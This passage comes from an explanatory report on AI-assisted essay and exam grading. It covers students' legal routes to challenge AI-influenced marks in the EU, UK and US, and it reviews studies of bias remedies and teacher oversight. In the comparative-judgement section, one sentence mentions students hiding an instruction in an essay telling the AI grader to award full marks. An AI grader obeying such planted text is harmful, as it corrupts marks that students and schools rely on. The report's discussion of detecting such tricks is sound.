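The school then has to act on the new mark. If the 3 put Omar in a lower class, the school has to reconsider that placement as well as change the number on the website. It should also check whether the upload cut off other students' essays, since some of those students won't have complained.

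A challenge fails if any one of these four conditions isn't met. If each held 70% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of wrong grades would be corrected.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, software intended to evaluate learning outcomes is high-risk, which brings duties for its vendor and for the school that uses it. The European Commission gives the example of a system that proposes grades for tests or assignments that count towards a final evaluation. A vendor therefore can't avoid the high-risk category by leaving the final decision to a teacher. A learning assistant is also high-risk if its reports inform end-of-term grades.

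The Commission's examples exclude from the high-risk category a tool that only averages existing marks and one that checks teachers' completed marking for unusual patterns. The second exemption looks too generous, because if the tool flags a mark as unusually high and a reviewer lowers it, AI has affected the student's grade without any of the high-risk protections. Plagiarism checks on homework are also outside the category, and detectors of AI writing may fall outside it for the same reason.

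The Commission set out its interpretation in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers them a strong indication of how regulators will act. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), thinks companies that market general-purpose AI for sensitive uses may not avoid the high-risk classification just by excluding those uses in their terms of service. That could matter when a teacher pastes essays into an ordinary chatbot that its maker advertises for grading.

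Three of the Act's duties would help Omar:

- The vendor must design the tool so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much and override it. The school must give that job to somebody with the necessary training and authority.
- The school must tell students that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them.
- A student can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision affects them significantly and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

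These cover the first two conditions for a challenge. The Act gives no right to a new mark, so whether a student can get one still depends on national law and the school's rules.

Students can't yet rely on these duties. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for education to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus doesn't explicitly postpone. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so a student who invoked the right today would have a weak case.

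Students could wait much longer if a tool is already in use by then. Such tools are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private school that adopts a tool in November 2027 might use it for years without having to tell students. But vendors often replace the models inside their products, and the duties would apply sooner if regulators counted a new model as a significant change.

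Some parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned emotion recognition in education, except for medical or safety reasons, which would make much of Charlie's classroom illegal in the EU. The law firm Cobalt notes that transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. These rules mainly cover chatbots that interact directly with people and the labelling of AI-generated content. They don't require a teacher to tell a student that a tool suggested the mark.

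The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, offers more today. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can generally ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A final grade that decides entry to a course could well have a significant enough effect, but a comment on a draft would not. The GDPR also helps students see the reasons for a grade. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, so the candidate can ask for a copy.

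### The United Kingdom

University students in England and Wales can take an unresolved complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering matters of academic judgement. The courts have taken a similar approach. A student can complain that the university lost a page or broke its own procedure, but not that an essay deserved a 68 when the marker gave it a 62.

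Dickinson argues that universities could lose this protection by using AI to mark. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter that requires an academic expert's opinion, and it doesn't accept that a decision qualifies merely because an academic made it. If the protection depends on an expert having formed a view of the work, a student can ask whether any expert did, and the OIA can examine that because it is a question of fact.

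The argument is persuasive where an academic approves marks without reading the essays. It is much weaker where an academic reads an essay, considers the AI's suggested mark and agrees with it, because the mark is still an expert's opinion, even if the suggestion influenced it. A successful complaint would also be more likely to get the essay re-marked than to get the student a particular mark.

Students have difficulty proving that AI was used in marking. In a case that the OIA published in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to an AI detector. That seems right, given how often detectors wrongly flag students' work, but the student had little other evidence. Dickinson points out that a marker who officially uses AI will give a different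 account.

Public exams have a stricter rule. Ofqual (2024) told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and it was concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Ofqual replaced this policy paper in July 2026, but confirmed in a notice, republished in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, that its regulatory approach is unchanged. In *Ofqual boss*, Ofqual's head, Bauckham (2026), doesn't expect AI to take over exam marking any time soon.

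The rule does not specify how much a human must do. Williamson's paper in some places describes AI as non-compliant when it is the "sole" marker, and in others when it is the "sole or primary" marker, and it treats the amount of human involvement needed as unresolved. Ofqual's 2024 paper distinguished AI, which it called adaptive and autonomous, from marking systems that follow fixed rules set by experts. By that definition, the formula behind the withdrawn A-level grades of 2020 would probably not have counted as AI.

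Ofqual's rule covers only regulated qualifications, so it doesn't apply to a university essay or an ordinary classroom mark. When colleges mark work themselves for a regulated qualification, the awarding body may add its own conditions. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* allows assessors to use AI but holds them fully accountable for the marks and feedback they give. A school pupil who disputes a mark for classwork can usually use only the school's complaints procedure.

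Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 departs from EU data-protection law by allowing automated decisions more freely, but a person affected by a significant one can still make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A decision counts as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it.

### The United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so a student has to rely on older laws. Schools and colleges that take federal money may not discriminate by race, colour or national origin (Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964), by sex (Title IX) or by disability (Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act). If a teacher enters a student's race and the tool lowers the mark because of it, the student has grounds for a complaint under Title VI.

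A tool that marks a group down without data on who belongs to it, as many of the graders described earlier seem to do, is much harder to challenge. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, which left federal agencies to enforce the rules against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules. A student who could show that a tool lowers English language learners' scores by half a mark would therefore struggle to get a federal remedy.

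The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets parents, and students once they turn 18 or enter college, inspect education records and ask for corrections. Asking for a correction would help Omar if his teacher had typed a 3 when she meant a 5, but he couldn't use it to argue that his essay deserved a better grade.

Federal guidance adds little to what a student can do. In a July 2025 letter, the Education Department told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI if they followed existing law, and set out principles, including that educators should lead its use. The letter gives students no right to a human re-mark.

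State laws mostly regulate schools and their staff. Ohio required its public school districts to adopt AI policies by July 2026, but such a policy doesn't necessarily give students a right to appeal a grade. Illinois bars community colleges from using AI as the sole source of instruction in place of a faculty member, though faculty may use it to support their teaching. That ban doesn't apply to an instructor who teaches the course and approves 150 AI-drafted grades.

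### When a teacher's approval counts

Many of these rules depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision. The table shows what might happen if a teacher glances at a tool's mark and approves it.

| Rule | What it turns on | Likely effect of a quick approval |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Whether the tool is intended to evaluate learning | The duties still apply |
| GDPR | Whether the decision was solely automated | The school can argue that it wasn't |
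| UK data-protection law | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Depends on what the teacher did |
| OIA complaints | Whether the dispute concerns academic judgement | The student must show that nobody exercised it |
| Ofqual's exam rule | Whether AI was the sole marker | Unclear |
| US courts | Whether staff used professional judgement | Judges will usually defer to the school |

The last row comes from *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), where the Supreme Court told judges to respect a faculty's academic decisions unless the people responsible did not actually exercise professional judgement. Dickinson makes almost the same argument about academic judgement in Britain.

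The AI Act is the exception because its high-risk category depends on the tool's purpose. Most of the other rules give schools a reason to describe even a brief check as a human decision. Britain's data-protection regulator reported in 2020 that Ofqual said its A-level model involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part, although the teachers couldn't change the calculated grades.

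In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. A student could argue that an AI tool's mark is also an automated decision when the teacher nearly always accepts it. But the teacher can read the essay itself, not only the score, which makes it easier for a school to show that she decided for herself.

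A school that says it checks everything also has to explain how AI saves it time, since Williamson points out that there is no efficiency gain if a human properly reviews every response. If a teacher instead approved 150 essays in 20 minutes, she averaged eight seconds on each, which is too little time to form an expert opinion of the work.

The school or its vendor has the records that would show this. Students usually don't have them, but those in the EU may be able to get some. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that people can find out when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data. By the same reasoning, Omar might learn when his teacher opened his essay, though perhaps not how long she spent on it.

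California's privacy regulations have one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. Under their rules on automated decisions, which apply from January 2027, the human reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations cover businesses, not public schools, and the education decisions they list are admissions, credentials, suspensions and expulsions, so they wouldn't help Omar with an ordinary grade. His teacher's approval would still fall short of their standard because, although she had the authority to change the 3, she hadn't read the second page.

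## What makes AI-assisted grading fairer and keeps judgement with teachers?

Students can challenge an unfair grade only after they receive it. To prevent unfair grades, vendors and schools can change the model, the information it receives, the way teachers work with it, or the checks on its use. Researchers have tested some of these changes, but they mostly measured accuracy or consistency and seldom whether groups of students were treated more equally.

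| Remedy | Evidence so far | Did the tests compare groups of students? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer rubrics and scored examples | Several tests | No |
| Score offsets | Recommended only | No test |
| Synthetic training essays | One preliminary test | Yes |
| Removing names and labels | Experiments that change only the name or label | Yes |
| A fresh session for each script | One small test | No |
| Teacher review of AI drafts | One randomised trial | No |
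| Mandatory checks of AI marks in mathematics | One small timing experiment | No |
| AI-assisted comparative judgement | Accounts by the company that runs it | Needs an independent test |
| Marking before seeing the AI's score | No trial with student work | No test |
| Audits, override logs, random checks, a right to refuse | Mostly recommended | No test |

### Clearer rubrics and scored examples

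A better rubric can help human markers, as Quinn's experiment with names suggested, but results for LLMs are mixed. When Kucia and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a full rubric for US school essays instead of just the scale, its QWK rose from 0.53 to 0.60. The rubric also reduced central tendency bias, as the standard deviation of the model's marks rose from 0.72 to 0.91 points, close to the human figure of 1.01.

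The full rubric lowered the average QWK from 0.32 to 0.24 on the language learners' essays, which the model marked for six traits at once. The grammar marks also clustered even more tightly. Kucia and colleagues suspect that several long descriptions in one prompt interfere with each other.

A marking key's precision seems to matter more than its length. *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) describes an early key that gave four points out of ten for factorising. GPT-5.1 awarded the points for any factorisation, even one that did not help solve the problem. The researchers rewrote their keys as small steps worth two or three points each and listed other acceptable methods.

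A list of methods covers only those the teacher thought of. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), an LLM sometimes gave lower marks to proofs that used a different method from the instructor's solution. A student who learned another method at a school abroad could lose marks for using it.

It is harder to tell how much scored examples help. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the official rubric and sample answers at different score levels for questions from the Massachusetts state test. Agreement with human raters was substantial in mathematics and science but varied in English. Every model had the examples, so the study can't compare grading with and without them. Five of its nine authors are affiliated with Colleague AI, whose platform the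 Washington teachers tried.

### One correction for everyone

To apply the offset that Kucia and colleagues propose, a school subtracts the tool's average error, measured on a human-marked sample, from every score:

corrected score = machine score − average (machine score − human score) in the sample

The table applies an offset to the earlier example, in which a tool under-marked language learners by 0.5 points and other students by 0.1, assuming a fifth of students are language learners.

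| | Human average | Machine average | Gap before | Gap after adding 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language learners (20%) | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Other students (80%) | 4.0 | 3.9 | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Everyone | 3.9 | 3.72 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Subgroup difference | | | −0.40 | −0.40 |

As with the ETS essays, the subgroup difference stays the same. Language learners still lose about a third of a point, while their classmates now gain slightly. The school might even stop looking for a problem because the overall figure is zero.

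Adjusting marks by a different set amount for each group would close the gap on average. But two identical essays would then get different marks because of their writers' official labels, which could itself be discrimination. Language learners whose essays the tool had scored correctly would also get marks that were too high. A better fix, if it worked, would be to find out which features of the writing trigger the penalty and change the tool's instructions or training.

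Kucia and colleagues calculated how many human-marked essays it takes to detect that a model is harsh or lenient. The median was 5 or 10, depending on the essay collection, but one case needed 1,460. The low figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers added essays five at a time and stopped as soon as the result was significant, and a result is sometimes significant by chance.

Measuring an error also takes more essays than detecting one. If a tool's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, ten essays are enough to estimate its average error only to within about half a point either way. Kucia and colleagues did not apply their offsets to new essays, so it is unknown how well they work in practice.

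### Synthetic essays

Another proposal is to have an LLM write extra training essays in the style of under-represented groups. In an ETS study, *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o five real essays with the same score, all by students of one racial group. They asked the models to guess the writers' race and then write new essays that matched the style and score.

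The researchers separated the essays with right guesses from those with wrong ones. They added between about 1,200 and 3,000 of them to the roughly 10,900 real essays used to train a small grading model, leaving out any meant to resemble White students' work. They tested each version of the model on 2,000 other real essays. The table gives the SMD for each group, where a positive figure means the model gave higher scores than the human raters.

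| Training data | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real essays only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Plus GPT-4 essays, right guess | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Plus GPT-4 essays, wrong guess | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Plus GPT-4o essays, right guess | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
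| Plus GPT-4o essays, wrong guess | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

In Badola and colleagues' study, the original model was slightly too generous to everybody. Adding synthetic essays removed most of that generosity for every group, including White students, but did not shrink the gap between groups, which started at 0.03. The effect was much the same as lowering every score by the same amount, so the figures support a narrower conclusion than the study's own, which is that synthetic essays can help to reduce bias.

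There was also little subgroup bias to remove, so this is a weak test of the idea. The small increases in the gap may be chance, since the test set had only 98 Asian students. Essays with a wrong guess worked about as well as those with a right one, so any benefit probably didn't come from capturing how a particular group writes. The researchers call the study preliminary, and they chose the best version of each model using the same 2,000 essays they used to report the results.

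### Hiding names and starting afresh

Removing names and labels takes little effort and prevents any bias that they trigger directly, such as the uneven praise and criticism that The Hechinger Report describes. To protect privacy, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues used software to extract the answer boxes from each scanned test, so GPT-5.1 received only the handwritten mathematics. An internal code linked each mark back to the student. They did not test whether removing identifying details changed anyone's marks.

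Anonymous grading can't hide a student's dialect, phrasing or choice of examples. Jadhav and colleagues found that automated grading penalised essays for their style, so they suggest that schools consider limiting it to objective tasks until there is an effective remedy.

The teacher can still take a student's circumstances into account after the tool has marked the anonymous essay.

*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* provides evidence for marking each script in a new session. A Grok model marked 50 graduate reports in two ways: each in a new session, and one after another in a session that kept the earlier marking. The two methods produced significantly different marks and student rankings. Agreement between their rankings was only 0.37 to 0.51, where 1 means an identical order. When the model re-marked a larger set of reports in new sessions, agreement between its rankings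 was at least 0.67.

Separate sessions therefore make marks less dependent on which reports the model marked earlier, but it is less clear that they make marks more accurate. In separate sessions, the model placed 42% of the reports that human markers had graded low in its bottom fifth, compared with 25% to 33% in continuous sessions. But those percentages imply only 12 low-graded reports, so the difference is five reports against three or four. The study did not compare groups of students.

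### The FeedbackWriter trial

The strongest test of a workflow is Lu and colleagues' randomised trial of FeedbackWriter, with 354 economics students and 11 teaching assistants at the University of Michigan. The teaching assistants commented on students' drafts, which the students then revised. For the first assignment, some teaching assistants worked with AI suggestions, while the others had the same screen, rubrics and bank of old comments but no AI suggestions. The two groups swapped for the second assignment.

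Revised drafts scored about 5 percentage points higher when the assistant had AI help, after adjustment for first-draft quality and other factors. Lu and colleagues report an effect size of 0.50. Dividing 5 points by the full spread of the scores (17 points) gives about 0.3, so they presumably divided by the smaller spread that remains after the adjustments.

Some of that gain may reflect how the researchers measured it. GPT-4o scored the drafts by the same procedure that produced the tool's suggestions, so students who followed the suggestions were revising to fit the way they would be scored. A separate test the day after the revisions were due, marked by people who didn't know which kind of feedback each student had received, showed no sign of extra learning. The averages were 59% with AI help and 56% without, but more of the tests from the group without AI help came from the much harder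 second assignment, which is enough to explain the gap.

FeedbackWriter leaves comment boxes and scores empty, so no comment or score reaches a student until a teaching assistant enters it. About half of the comments assistants sent started as AI suggestions, and another fifth came from a bank of old comments. However, the tool's judgement on each rubric item stands unless the assistant reverses it. The design therefore protects assistants' control over comments better than their control over the judgements behind the score.

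The assistants saved no time with the tool, but they wrote more feedback, averaging 286 words per essay instead of 157. The trial shows that reviewed AI feedback can improve revisions, but Lu and colleagues did not report results by student group, so it does not show whether all groups benefit equally.

### Mandatory checks in mathematics

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues saved time grading ten-minute handwritten tests in two mathematics courses in Brussels. GPT-5.1 marked each answer five times in separate runs. A human grader then saw the answer, all five marks and the model's reasons, and had to accept or overrule the highest mark.

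Six experienced graders marked sets of 30 answers both by hand and with AI help, in different orders. AI help cut marking time by an average of 23%, though the paper's introduction gives 16%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1% to 41%, because the estimate rests on only six questions. In two of the 12 comparisons, the grader was slower with AI. The timing also left out writing and refining the marking keys, work that a teacher could spread over many students in a large course but not over one class of 30.

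Taking the highest of five marks protects students from an unlucky low one, but it also raises marks more for students whose work the model marks inconsistently. If an answer's marks have a standard deviation of one point, the highest of five will be about 1.2 points above the average on typical assumptions, while an answer that gets the same mark every time gains nothing. The rule also makes the remaining mistakes more generous, and the Michigan assistants found generous mistakes harder to notice than strict ones.

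A person still had to check every answer, because no threshold for disagreement among the five marks reliably separated real errors from harmless variation. The researchers had hoped to use this disagreement to identify answers that needed attention. In about 3% of comparisons, the model and a grader differed by more than the human graders ever differed from each other.

Agreement was otherwise about as good as between two human graders. Typical disagreements with the model also shrank when graders could see its mark, which the team took as a sign of anchoring. The team concludes that the workflow maintains fairness, but its evidence is about agreement between markers and doesn't compare student groups.

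These results may not extend to harder mathematics. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses*, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on solution quality ratings 87% of the time, while the LLM agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time. On one later part of a problem, the figures were 93% and 33%. The LLM often found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily than the assistants did.

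### Comparing essays instead of scoring them

In comparative judgement, a marker sees two essays and chooses the better one. A statistical model combines many such choices into a scale, usually with a formula like this:

probability that essay A beats essay B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the estimated qualities of the two essays. No More Marking has run such assessments for ten years, and its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* explains how the company now has AI make some of the choices. One clear advantage of the method over an LLM grader is that a judge who has to pick a winner can't give every essay a middling mark.

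No More Marking says that when people do 10% of the judging, a person sees every essay twice, which implies about 20 comparisons per essay. Human judges could then catch tricks such as an instruction hidden in an essay to award full marks, and students who know this may be less likely to try them.

Two human comparisons would do little to correct a consistent bias, though. For example, an AI might choose a language learner's essay over equally good essays by other students only 40% of the time, while human judges choose it half the time. Over 18 AI comparisons and two human ones, the essay would win 8.2 on average instead of 10. It would win 8 with no human judges, so they would recover only a tenth of the lost wins unless somebody compares their choices with the AI's and acts on the difference.

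The company that sells the service also evaluates it, so schools need independent results, including results by student group. A rank is harder to explain to a student than a rubric score, because no list of criteria shows where the essay lost marks.

### Marking before seeing the AI's score

The most direct protection against anchoring is to hide the AI's score until the teacher has entered her own. The software could then show her only the essays where the two scores differ by more than a set amount. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned teachers to mark student work before or after seeing an AI score. The closest test is the small experiment in which trainee teachers predicted grades, and the order made no significant difference there.

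The assistants in Michigan said they formed their own view before seeing the AI's output, but FeedbackWriter did not require this. Neither the trial of explanations by Goulas and colleagues nor their trial with student names is designed to compare forming a view before seeing the AI's output with forming one afterwards.

### Audits, logs and random checks

An audit by subgroup takes more essays than one class can provide, though a school district or a vendor could have enough. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a school would need about 190 double-marked essays from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points between groups.

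FeedbackWriter kept an override log, which records each time a teacher changes the tool's mark. Lu and colleagues suggest using disagreements between markers and the tool to find vague rubric items. They also suggest showing markers the items on which the tool is most often overruled, so they know which ones to check.

A log of teachers' corrections can be misleading about fairness on its own, because it includes only the mistakes that teachers noticed. Suppose the tool wrongly marks 30% of language learners' essays and 6% of other students' essays, and teachers correct 10% of the marks in the first group and 5% in the second. Teachers have then caught a third of the mistakes for language learners and five-sixths for other students, although from the log alone they would seem to be taking extra care with language learners.

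To learn the true error rates, a school needs people to mark a random sample without seeing the tool's scores. The Brussels team had teaching assistants do this for some answers. The sample has to include work that the software didn't flag, since the flags missed real errors. It also has to be fairly large. If 3% of marks are badly wrong, a random sample of 15 essays has a 37% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 100 has a 95% chance.

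Even a good log records only what the teacher did, not how the tool arrived at its mark. Experts themselves have difficulty explaining this for current models, according to Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026). A school could also misuse the log by questioning teachers who often override the tool, which would discourage overriding, the behaviour the school needs most.

Teachers' power to refuse a tool is still only a union demand, and none of these studies tested whether it makes grades fairer. The practical argument for it is that finding bias in an audit doesn't help if the school has to keep using the tool until its contract ends. A teacher who notices a problem in October also shouldn't have to wait for an audit the next summer.

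### Time saved and scrutiny given

In the two workflow studies, the Michigan assistants used AI help to give fuller feedback and saved no time, while the Brussels graders saved time on short answers with precise marking keys. Neither study gives reason to expect a large time saving on essays that a teacher still reads carefully.

A teacher could use some of the saved time for checking. On the optimistic assumption that the 23% saving applies to 150 essays at ten minutes each, she would finish in about 19 hours instead of 25. Marking a random 15 of them without the tool's help would add only about 35 minutes, because she would have to read those essays anyway.
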